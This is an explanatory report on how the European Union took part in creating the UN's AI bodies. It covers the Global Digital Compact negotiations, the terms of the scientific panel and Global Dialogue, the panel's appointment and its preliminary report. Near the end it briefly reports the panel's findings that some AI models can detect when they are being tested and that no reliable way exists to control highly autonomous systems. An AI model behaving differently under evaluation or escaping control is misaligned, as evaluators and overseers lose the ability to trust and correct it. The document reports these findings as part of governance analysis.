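# The European Union and UN governance of AI: the Global Digital Compact, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

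## What are the UN's AI bodies, and who speaks for the EU in them?

The United Nations set up two bodies for artificial intelligence between 2023 and 2026. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), 40 experts who assess existing research and report once a year. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments discuss AI rules with companies, researchers and civil society. Both come from the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024.

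The European Union took part in the talks on the Global Digital Compact, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It already had a binding law, the AI Act, which entered into force a few weeks before the Compact was adopted. When the Global Dialogue first met, in Geneva in July 2026, the official who spoke for the EU came from the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT), which had drafted the AI Act. The EU is not a member of the UN, though, and has no vote there. It makes most of its statements at the UN jointly with its 27 member states, so working out whose position a statement expresses takes some care.

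The main dates are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | The UN Secretary-General convenes a High-Level Advisory Body on AI |
| December 2023 | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report |
| 19 September 2024 | The Advisory Body publishes its final report |
| 22 September 2024 | UN member states adopt the Compact |
| 26 August 2025 | The General Assembly adopts Resolution 79/325, the terms of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue |
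| 12 February 2026 | The General Assembly appoints the UN Panel |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva |

### The Advisory Body

The process began when Secretary-General António Guterres convened a group of experts for twelve months. Its 39 members came from government, business and civil society in 33 countries and served in their personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They published an interim report in under two months. For the final report, they consulted more than 2,000 people and reviewed over 250 written submissions, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

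That final report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), gives the majority position of the body's members, none of whom had to endorse every point. It notes that governments, companies and international organisations had already produced hundreds of guides, frameworks and principles for AI, but that none of them covered the whole world. The members saw three problems: many countries had no say, the initiatives might become incompatible regimes, and compliance often depended on goodwill.

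To show the first problem, they counted the members of seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. The sample consisted of the OECD and G20 principles on AI (both 2019), the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention, a 2022 declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a 2023 statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024). Of the UN's 193 member states, seven belonged to all seven: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 belonged to none.

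The first figure is less striking than it looks, because the seven countries are the G7 and the sample included a G7 statement, so no other country could have scored seven out of seven. The figure of 118 is more informative. Those countries include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group. This count also depends on the sample. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions on AI from 2024, all of which involved nearly the whole UN membership. It therefore measured exclusion from initiatives outside the UN, which barely affects Europe. Three EU members are among the seven countries, and nearly all the others belong to the Eastern European and Western groups, which together account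 for only one of the 118.

The Advisory Body made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel on AI, with an annual report, quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and ad hoc reports when new risks appear. The precedents it had in mind were the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and its committee on atomic radiation.
2. A policy dialogue on AI governance, twice a year, where governments would compare their approaches and voluntarily share serious AI incidents.
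3. An AI standards exchange, to keep a register of definitions and technical standards and to spot the gaps.
4. A capacity development network, offering training, computing power and datasets to researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. A global fund for AI, to pay for capacity where it is lacking.
6. A global AI data framework, with common definitions and principles for looking after data.
7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat, to coordinate the other six.

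UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact three days after the report came out. In it, they agreed to create the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and the EU later welcomed both.

### What the two bodies may and may not do

It took another eleven months to settle how the panel and the dialogue would work. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, traces the process from an outline in February 2025 through five drafts to adoption on 26 August. The result is Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

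Neither body can make rules, because the Panel's task is to report and the Dialogue's is to discuss, though no clause in the resolution forbids rule-making. The Assembly also confined both to the non-military domain, so neither covers autonomous weapons, which the Advisory Body had raised as a serious concern.

The Panel's work is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It owes the UN one summary report a year, with thematic briefs where it sees a need, and the report has to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive". The experts may set out the evidence on a risk, in other words, but they are not there to tell a government which law to pass. Nothing in the mandate provides for them to test AI models or run studies of their own. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may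 share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN staff are ineligible. The Secretary-General recommends the 40 names and the General Assembly appoints them. (The AI Act has a scientific panel too, which advises the European Commission and has nothing to do with this one.)

The Dialogue lasts at most two days a year and takes place alongside another UN conference, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its topics include safe and trustworthy systems, human rights, human oversight, open-source models, and the shortage of skills and computing power in developing countries. Another is interoperability, which in these debates means that different countries' AI rules can work together without being identical. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary at the end, and governments do not negotiate its text. In 2027, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue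 are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation. The results feed into a review of the Compact, during which the Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue.

The resolution provides for less than the Advisory Body had proposed. The Dialogue meets once a year instead of twice, its list of topics omits the sharing of AI incidents, and there is no new AI office. The Secretary-General has to staff both bodies "within existing resources and mandates", and the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to donate, for instance towards the travel of delegates from developing countries.

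On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, over an objection from the United States, according to the United Nations report *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Guterres said there had been more than 2,600 candidates in his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The first Dialogue followed in July. Most of the UN's members attended by either of two published counts. The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, gave more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026). The co-chairs' summary gives 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026).

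### How the EU acts at the UN

Only states can be members of the General Assembly. The EU is an observer, and the UN General Assembly's *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011) gave it its present rights in May of that year. EU representatives may speak among the major groups, circulate documents, and present proposals and amendments orally. They may not vote, co-sponsor resolutions or put forward candidates, and their amendments go to a vote only if a member state asks for one. Each of the EU's 27 governments casts its own vote.

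The EU itself decides who speaks for it. The rules are in the Council of the European Union's *EU Statements in multilateral organisations* (2011), which the governments endorsed in October 2011. By default an EU representative delivers the statement. In New York or Geneva this is often someone from the EU delegation, which is part of the EEAS. But the member states can also ask one of themselves to do it, notably the country that holds the six-month presidency of the Council. The opening words of a statement indicate whose position it is. A statement "on behalf of the European Union" concerns only the EU's own actions or responsibilities. One "on behalf of the EU and its Member States" expresses a position they share, and this is the usual wording in EU statements on the UN's AI bodies.

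The speaker has changed with the occasion:

- In August 2025, when the Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, Denmark spoke for the EU. It held the presidency at the time. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* has a summary of what its representative said.
- In September 2025, at a meeting in New York to launch the Dialogue, Latvia's foreign minister Baiba Braže read the European Union's *High-level Multi-stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue* (2025). Latvia did not hold the presidency.
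- In February 2026, after the vote on the Panel, it was the turn of Cyprus, which did. Its representative spoke for 15 countries outside the EU as well, Canada, Australia and South Korea among them.
- In June 2026 Daphné Barbotte of the EU delegation in New York addressed the Panel's co-chairs with the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026).
- In July 2026, at the first Dialogue, Roberto Viola, the Director-General of DG CONNECT, delivered the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

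Individual member states have also helped run the process. Sweden and Zambia led the talks on the Compact, Spain and Costa Rica shared the work on Resolution 79/325, and Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the first Dialogue. These posts are poor evidence of EU influence on the result, because a facilitator is supposed to broker among all 193 countries, though having members in them probably does the EU no harm.

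### DG CONNECT's part

DG CONNECT has a formal but shared mandate for international work on AI. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed the Office inside DG CONNECT and made it responsible for promoting "the Union approach to trustworthy AI" abroad and contributing to international cooperation on AI regulation. The Office must coordinate this work with the member states, and the EEAS keeps its functions in foreign and security policy.

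The department also has an adviser on the subject, Juha Heikkilä. He develops the international side of the EU's AI strategy and works with other countries bilaterally and multilaterally, according to the OECD's undated profile *Juha Heikkilä*. The profile does not mention the UN specifically.

More direct evidence of DG CONNECT's role in the UN talks comes from 2024. After the facilitators circulated a first draft of the Compact on 1 April, DG CONNECT, the EEAS and the European University Institute in Florence invited civil society groups, engineers, companies and academics in the EU to comment on the draft and on the EU's priorities. The aim, according to the EUI (2024) announcement, was to channel their views "into the EU’s negotiating position". DG CONNECT therefore helped to gather material for that position, but it is not clear from the announcement how much of the position it wrote.

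The EU's digital foreign policy paper of June 2025 is even harder to attribute to one department. The European Commission issued *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2025) jointly with the High Representative, the EU's foreign policy chief, who heads the EEAS. In it they promised to stay "actively involved" in carrying out the Compact and to avoid duplicating existing work, but they didn't name a department. The annex mentions the AI Office's work with the OECD and with AI safety institutes in countries such as Japan and the United Kingdom, but has no entry for the UN Panel or the Dialogue. This is only weak evidence, because the Assembly had not yet agreed the terms of either in June 2025. A year later, the European Commission's stocktaking note for ministers, *An International Digital Strategy for the European Union* (2026), had one sentence on the Dialogue, which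 said that the EU had been engaging in it "openly and constructively".

Viola spoke in Geneva for the member states as well as for the EU, and the EU's ambassador, Deike Potzel, took part beside him, so his appearance doesn't establish who wrote the EU's statements. The 2011 rules also keep the drafting of sensitive statements "internal and consensual", so outsiders can't tell how much of the text came from DG CONNECT, the EEAS or the 27 governments. DG CONNECT, the department in charge of the AI Act, may well have supplied the passages on AI regulation, but that is a guess.

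### The AI Act

The law behind DG CONNECT's standing in these debates is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states reached a political deal on 8 December 2023. The Parliament adopted the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, did so on 21 May 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. The duties depend on the risk a system poses. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring and AI that manipulates people in ways likely to do them serious harm. It allows high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness, if the provider manages the risks, documents the system and makes human oversight possible. It also requires that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot and that deepfakes carry a label. Separate rules apply to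 general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their providers must supply technical documentation and have a policy for complying with copyright law, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules on these models, according to the encyclopedia article *European Artificial Intelligence Office*, and the office that does this work is part of DG CONNECT. Most other AI systems face no new obligations under the Act, and it does not cover purely military ones.

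## What did the EU support and oppose in the Global Digital Compact?

The EU supported the Compact from the start. It wanted an agreement on human rights, internet access and a continuing role for companies, engineers and civil society in digital governance. Most of its objections came in 2024, once drafts were available, and mainly concerned new UN mechanisms: a fund for AI, talks between governments on data rules, and bodies that might include only governments.

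### What the EU asked for before the drafts

The first text, by the European Union (2023), was a 25-page contribution on eight themes, from school internet connections to disinformation. Diplomats from the member states agreed it in a working party on 8 March 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *European Union Contribution to the Global Digital Compact* (2023). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, probably compiled the document, because a leftover link in the published file leads to an EEAS network folder of "EU contribution fiches", though much of the content describes laws that the Commission had proposed.

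Two of the EU's positions help to explain the later disputes. The EU wanted the internet to remain governed by decentralised bodies in which engineers, companies and civil society work alongside governments, and it backed the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly UN meeting open to all of them. It also wanted data to flow across borders, but only while "preserving its regulatory autonomy" over data protection and privacy. The EU already had a strict privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and hoped that other countries would keep bringing their laws closer to it.

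By 11 December 2023, when the European Union next set out its expectations in New York, the talks had turned to the UN's own role. The EU said the UN should bring together governments, online platforms, academics, engineers and civil society, because no other organisation could do so in the same way. It also wanted AI to complement human labour rather than replace it. It did not propose any new institution for AI.

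On 12 February 2024 the EU's ambassador to the UN in New York, Stavros Lambrinidis, gave the European Union's seven priorities:

1. Human rights online as well as offline, with a UN human rights advisory service on technology and clear responsibilities for platforms.
2. Secure connections, digital skills and investment in infrastructure, to close the digital divides.
3. Technology that serves health, education, gender equality and the environment.
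4. Protection from online harm, especially for children.
5. A risk-based and human rights-based approach to AI, in line with the existing UNESCO and OECD texts.
6. An open, global internet, with the IGF as the main forum for governing it.
7. A UN that convenes all the groups with a stake in digital governance.

Under the fifth priority, Lambrinidis commended the Advisory Body for its "significant effort" on the interim report but did not endorse any particular proposal in it.

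### New UN bodies

Sweden and Zambia, the facilitators, revised their April 2024 draft in May and again in June. Under the June text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), governments would have agreed to a scientific panel, a yearly dialogue on AI, an AI fund, an office for digital cooperation and a round of talks on data.

Lambrinidis replied for the European Union on 1 July. He called his remarks immediate ones because the member states were still studying the draft. He said the EU could not support "centralized multilateral structures that marginalise the multi-stakeholder approach". He argued that governments depend on engineers, companies, academics and civil society for guidance on digital policy, and that a decentralised system keeps those groups involved.

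This left the EU some room to accept new UN bodies, since it had ruled out only those that sideline other stakeholders. Lambrinidis welcomed the changes that the facilitators had already made to the proposed bodies. He looked forward to discussing the scientific panel "in more detail", but did not commit the EU to supporting it. The EU also wanted to avoid duplication. In April, the European Union's *Statement on behalf of the EU and its Member States* (2024) had asked for clear links between the Compact and the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN's older process on digital development, so that the two would not repeat each other's work.

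The G77 and China, a negotiating group of more than 130 developing countries, wanted a larger role for the UN. In its *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, delivered on 29 February 2024, the group asked for "the vital leading role by the UN in AI governance" and for all countries to take part as equals.

There is a good argument for this. Every state has one vote in the General Assembly, whereas most developing countries had no part in the non-UN AI initiatives that the Advisory Body counted. Multistakeholder meetings are open in principle, but a small developing country may have no AI company to send and little money to send anyone else. Its government could reasonably suspect that the format gives rich countries extra representation.

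In an October 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, the political scientists Stephanie Hofmann and Patryk Pawlak explained that the EU also feared internet governance would drift into intergovernmental forums, and from there to top-down control of the internet. Some governments were already using new technologies to tighten control over their citizens. Hofmann and Pawlak added that the EU wanted the IGF to have a stronger role in carrying out the Compact, but the G77 opposed this.

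The wording on the Global Dialogue moved closer to the EU's position. The June draft described a meeting that "brings together Member States", with other stakeholders supplying inputs. In the adopted Compact, the Dialogue involves governments and all relevant stakeholders.

### Data governance

The disagreement over data was about who should write the rules. The April draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* listed "equitable international data governance" as one of its five objectives. The first revision, which the United Nations circulated in May, kept the word "international", but by June the objective had become "equitable and interoperable data governance".

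However, the idea remained later in the June draft. Governments would have asked the President of the General Assembly to appoint two facilitators and start deliberations "towards international data governance arrangements". These might have included common standards for collecting, storing, using and transferring data, as well as rules on liability.

On data, the EU said it "cannot support an intergovernmental framework in that critical space", but it welcomed the same paragraph's link to discussions on data principles at the UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD). The CSTD is a body of governments, so the EU can't have been objecting to governments discussing data at the UN. It presumably liked that the CSTD discussion included other stakeholders and was about principles rather than negotiated rules.

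Lambrinidis did not elaborate, but the 2023 contribution suggests a motive. The EU had said it meant to keep its regulatory autonomy, and a global framework negotiated among 193 countries might have been weaker than the GDPR or at odds with it.

At least one member state, Denmark, put the point more gently. Its *Ambassadorial-level GDC meeting on rev2* has a sentence on the CSTD almost identical to the EU's, but the Danish delegation left out the refusal and said it remained open to further discussions on responsible data governance.

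Data was a priority for the G77, which wanted international rules that reflected "the views and interests of all countries", as well as cross-border data flows that served development without creating monopolies. Without such rules, countries with little market power have to accept what the large markets and companies decide. The facilitators partly agreed, writing in their June draft that uncoordinated regulation had contributed to "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it". The EU had also shown concern about this in 2023, when it offered to help emerging markets draw up rules against a "data-extractive model".

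Governments dropped the facilitators from the adopted Compact and instead asked the CSTD to set up a working group. The group holds a multistakeholder dialogue on data governance and is to report to the General Assembly, with recommendations, by its 2026–27 session. Governments will then continue the discussion at the UN. The G77 kept data governance on the UN agenda, but without a mandate to negotiate rules.

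### The AI fund

Under the June draft, governments would have asked the Secretary-General to establish a Global Fund for AI for Sustainable Development. He would have consulted potential public, private and philanthropic donors and reported back within a year.

Lambrinidis said that the EU still did not understand the new fund's "added-value" and that the fund would divert scarce money from existing instruments. According to Hofmann and Pawlak, Germany objected more specifically that the UN could already pay for digital projects through the digital window of its Joint SDG Fund. (The SDGs, or Sustainable Development Goals, are the UN's development targets for 2030.) The June draft also mentioned that window, a few paragraphs after the new fund.

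Developing countries had reason to want the money, since an agreement on how to govern AI is of limited use to a country that can't afford to use AI. The G77 asked for financing, technology transfer and training, and wanted the Compact's follow-up to monitor whether they arrived. In its own statement, the Bangladesh Mission to the UN (2024) stressed the "critical need for capacity building" in the least developed countries.

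That September, the Advisory Body's co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika (2024), publicly called for a fund to support data sharing, digital infrastructure and local AI businesses. Another member, Wendy Hall, compared the problem with climate change in the Inquirer's *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech*, saying that rich countries had acted for themselves and left the global South without the means to respond.

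The EU's objection is strongest if donors have a fixed budget, because then a new fund mostly moves money around and adds overheads. It is weaker if the existing instruments don't pay for AI. Some evidence that they didn't comes from *In the web*, a policy alert published by the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, just after the Compact's adoption. According to the alert, the digital part of Global Gateway, the EU's overseas investment programme, had so far funded only connectivity in partner countries. The new fund was meant to pay for computing power and AI skills.

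In the adopted Compact, governments encouraged more investment, particularly from companies and philanthropists, but did not create the fund. They asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing that took account of the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund.

### Human rights and the right to development

The EU regretted "the weakening of the human rights references" in the June draft. Lambrinidis gave the example of the advisory service on technology that the EU had supported in February, through which the UN human rights office would advise any government or company that asked. In the June draft, governments only took note of the office's efforts to set up the service "within existing resources", so it would get no new money. Lambrinidis asked for stronger language.

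Hofmann and Pawlak report a related dispute over development. G77 countries wanted human oversight of technology to "put sustainable development at the centre". After the EU pushed back, the final wording was oversight "in ways that advance sustainable development and the full enjoyment of human rights".

The G77 also wanted references to a "right to development". According to Hofmann and Pawlak, the EU regarded this as an undefined right that could dilute existing ones. For example, a government could plausibly argue that a ban on selling it surveillance technology violated its right to develop safely. The General Assembly had already proclaimed the right in a 1986 declaration, and to poor countries it expresses the reasonable idea that poverty also stops people from enjoying their rights. The phrase stayed in the adopted Compact.

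### What governments adopted

On 11 July the facilitators put the third revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), under a silence procedure, which meant it would pass unless a government objected by a deadline. They had narrowed the Compact's fifth objective from AI and other emerging technologies to AI alone. On 10 July the EEAS had briefed the member states' working party on cyber issues about the Compact, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Global Digital Compact/Presentation by the EEAS* (2024).

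The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* reports that more than ten states raised objections under the silence procedure before the September summit. As the summit opened on 22 September, Russia tabled an amendment to the Pact for the Future, to which the Compact is an annex. The General Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact that day.

In the AI chapter, governments recognise the need for a "risk-based approach", which the EU had asked for in February. They promise to promote transparency, accountability and human oversight of AI systems, and to make their approaches to AI governance more compatible by sharing good practice. In June the facilitators had proposed a firmer commitment, to support interoperable norms and safety standards.

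In February the G77 hoped that the Advisory Body's final report would feed into the Compact, but the report came out only three days before the Compact was adopted. Negotiators spent the spring and summer arguing over the interim report and the successive drafts. The EU's 2023 contribution and its statements up to July 2024 predate the final report, so the positions below address the underlying ideas rather than the report's recommendations.

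| Advisory Body's recommendation | EU's stated position, March 2023 to July 2024 | What governments agreed in the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Willing to discuss it in more detail | To establish an independent panel within the UN |
| Policy dialogue, twice a year | None found on the dialogue itself; valued the UN as a convener | To start a Global Dialogue alongside existing UN meetings |
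| AI standards exchange | None found on an exchange; wanted human rights reflected in standard-setting | No exchange; a call on standards bodies to work together |
| Capacity development network | None found on a network; supported capacity-building in general | No network; partnerships and use of existing UN mechanisms |
| Global fund for AI | Saw no added value and feared it would divert scarce money | No fund; a request for voluntary financing options |
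| Global AI data framework | None found on an AI framework; opposed an intergovernmental one for data in general | No AI framework; a CSTD working group on data governance |
| AI office in the UN Secretariat | None found on an AI office; opposed centralised structures that sideline stakeholders | No AI office; a request to propose a general digital office, built on the existing technology envoy's |

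### How much influence analysts thought the EU had

Hofmann and Pawlak thought that the final text included the EU's "human-centred" description of digital change, and that the negotiations showed the EU could build alliances on controversial issues.

This may give the EU too much credit. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also argued for human rights and multistakeholder governance in February 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), an automatically generated record. The final wording is consistent with pressure from any of them.

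Hofmann and Pawlak argued that the EU, by keeping human rights apart from development, gave China an opening to link the two and win G77 support. They recommended that the EU take the G77's concerns seriously and seek out partners such as Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. They also argued that the EEAS, which negotiated in New York, could not use the Commission's ample resources for digital policy. A special envoy for digital affairs might connect the two bodies.

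ECFR wanted the EU to reverse its position on financing. It said the EU should lead a global AI fund, pay into it from Global Gateway, and let entrepreneurs from partner countries use European supercomputers. It argued that this was in the EU's interest because further fragmentation of technology rules would weaken the EU's power to regulate. ECFR wrongly treated the fund as something the Compact already recommended, but governments had left the financing question open, so the EU could still have taken the advice.

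## How did the EU try to keep the UN scientific panel independent?

The Compact committed governments to a scientific panel on AI, but left open who would choose the scientists and whether governments could review what they wrote. In the negotiation that followed, richer countries wanted governments kept out of the Panel's work. Published accounts mostly describe these countries as a group, so there is less evidence of what the EU itself argued. Once the Panel existed, the EU pressed the Panel's members about their ties to companies.

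### The drafts of 2025

Spain and Costa Rica, the facilitators, opened the talks on 17 January 2025 and circulated a zero draft on 19 March. Governments had completed five readings of it by 12 May, according to the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. The rules for choosing the experts changed several times.

The zero draft proposed a committee of 20 experts, appointed by the Secretary-General, and a second body of 40 members alongside it (*Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, 2025). In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), the academics Morse, Trager and Lall proposed a version of this, with a council of 40 member states and a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, to give the Panel political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility.

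On 15 May the facilitators proposed a single 40-member panel, chosen by an independent appointment committee. Governments would have nominated and elected ten of the committee's members, and the Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*.

The second revision followed on 4 June. In a covering letter (United Nations, 2025), the facilitators said it contained "bridging proposals" on the points where governments disagreed. Global Partners Digital, a digital rights group, called the draft "a clear regression" in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) because it gave governments more control over appointments and confined other stakeholders to one plenary segment of the Dialogue. The G77 and China couldn't support the draft either. They wanted more help for developing countries in writing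 their own AI policies, and insisted that governments come first in global AI governance.

Several safeguards in the adopted text date from the third revision, of 24 June. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists a ban on UN employees, a limit of two members per nationality and a firm duty to disclose conflicts of interest. The revision also allowed the Panel to consult outside experts.

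The fourth revision, of 17 July, applied the limit to affiliations instead of nationalities. It would also have had governments negotiate a declaration on AI governance in time for the Compact's review, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Chan Valverde (2025), the Costa Rican facilitator, and her Spanish counterpart gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Governments evidently kept bargaining after that, because the resolution the Assembly adopted on 26 August had limits on both nationality and affiliation, and consultations on "common understandings" instead of a declaration.

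### How close governments should be to the scientists

The fullest account of the main dispute is the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc. The bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could give the Panel administrative and governance guidance, and it wanted more say in nominating experts. The richer countries "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

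Oweke was a party to the dispute and doesn't name the EU. His account has some support from France, which told the Panel's co-chairs in June 2026 that it had tried to secure their independence when governments were drafting the mandate.

Governments do not have the role in the UN Panel's reports that they have in those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). At the IPCC, scientists are responsible for assessing the evidence, but governments help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. A plenary of all IPCC member states also decides the rules on conflicts of interest and on how reports are prepared. Governments appoint the UN Panel's members, and its co-chairs brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

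One advantage of the IPCC's design is that a government will find it hard to disown a summary it has approved sentence by sentence. The same design would also have let developing countries steer the Panel towards questions that matter to them, which is valuable if most AI research takes place elsewhere.

Line-by-line approval by governments is slow and exposes a report to some political pressure. An IPCC cycle takes six or seven years, according to Oweke, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A report on AI that took six years would be too out of date to be useful. Line-by-line approval would also have let the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based, contest every sentence about them. Without it, the US can't block a finding, though it can still ignore the report.

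For an annual report on AI, the richer countries probably had the better argument about approval. Their case against any government guidance was weaker, since governments could have helped choose the questions without editing the answers. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague final resolution that did not say how the Panel would set its rules of procedure. This left the members free of government control, but they had to work out for themselves how to handle conflicts of interest and disagreements.

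When the Assembly adopted the resolution, Denmark said on the EU's behalf that it was "not entirely satisfied with the final text". It is not clear which parts the EU disliked. It may have objected to the loss of the independent appointment committee or the missing rules of procedure, but it may just as easily have objected to something about the Dialogue.

### The appointment of the Panel

The Secretary-General issued an open call for candidates in October 2025, according to IISD, a sustainable development think tank. He announced his 40 choices on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed them eight days later. It would probably have done so without a vote, but the United States asked for one. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

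According to the United Nations, the US representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. This is hard to defend as a description of the Panel, which summarises research and may not prescribe policy in its reports. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process might lead, because an earlier draft had provided for negotiations on a declaration. Two of the Panel's 40 experts are American professors.

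Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists him as Managing Director of Human-Centric AI at Sberbank, which is a senior post but not the head of the bank. Either role would raise the concern about a conflict of interest.

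Cyprus, speaking for the EU and its partners, called on the members to "uphold the scientific excellence and independence of the Panel", on which its legitimacy would depend. Ukraine joined this statement despite abstaining. The United Kingdom urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

Ten of the 40 members come from EU countries: two from Germany and one each from Austria, Belgium, Finland, France, Italy, Latvia, Poland and Spain. That is a quarter of the Panel, while EU countries make up 14% of the UN's membership. The ten serve as individuals, and some work outside the EU, for example at Cambridge or Princeton.

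### What the EU asked the co-chairs

The Panel elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, twelve days before their preliminary report came out.

The European Union asked many questions, some of them only in writing. It asked how the Panel handled conflicts of interest, since many of the experts also work for large technology firms, AI labs or state research bodies. It also wanted safeguards to prevent those organisations from joining or accessing the Panel's internal deliberations.

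Oweke found that four panel members hold primary posts at large US technology companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Silvio Savarese of Salesforce and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The first three are the members from France and Italy and one of the two from Germany, so the EU's question was largely about experts from its own countries. Excluding such people would deprive the panel of knowledge that outsiders lack, since companies build the most advanced systems. But it is difficult to use that knowledge without letting an employer influence the findings.

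Ressa replied that members had to keep their disclosures of interests up to date, and that the Panel had confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who could see its documents or attend its meetings. She distinguished interest in the Panel's work, which she considered healthy, from interference. Her answer is in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic and unofficial transcript.

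Bengio said the members had agreed on a procedure for handling disagreements at a meeting in Madrid in April. At the end of the drafting, each member could review the whole text and either sign off or have a dissent stated at the end of the report. No single member could block the report. Nobody dissented, because the members had negotiated until they could all accept the text. Ressa acknowledged that forty scientists who must agree "build toward the center", so governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

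The EU also proposed nine subjects for the Panel's thematic briefs:

- recent developments in AI
- the environment
- human rights due diligence
- education
- the labour market
- children
- cybersecurity
- malicious use by non-state actors
- AI's contribution to development and well-being

Ressa listed the briefs under discussion as the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance instruments, and the use of AI in space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets.

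In its last question at the meeting, the EU asked how the Panel would point out a need for regulation without overstepping its mandate. Bengio answered that the Panel would make no recommendations, because making them would quickly politicise it. Some governments hoped for recommendations. The G77 asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China wanted practical ones. India, although a G77 member, asked the Panel to avoid prescribing policy.

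### The preliminary report

The members had about three months between their first meeting and publication. In the report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes AI as improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. Tests are becoming less informative as models master them, and some models can detect when they are being tested. The members found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. When the report was published, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

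They also found that few countries have much influence over AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, but it works badly or not at all in most of the world's 7,000 languages. In Tigrinya, spoken in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

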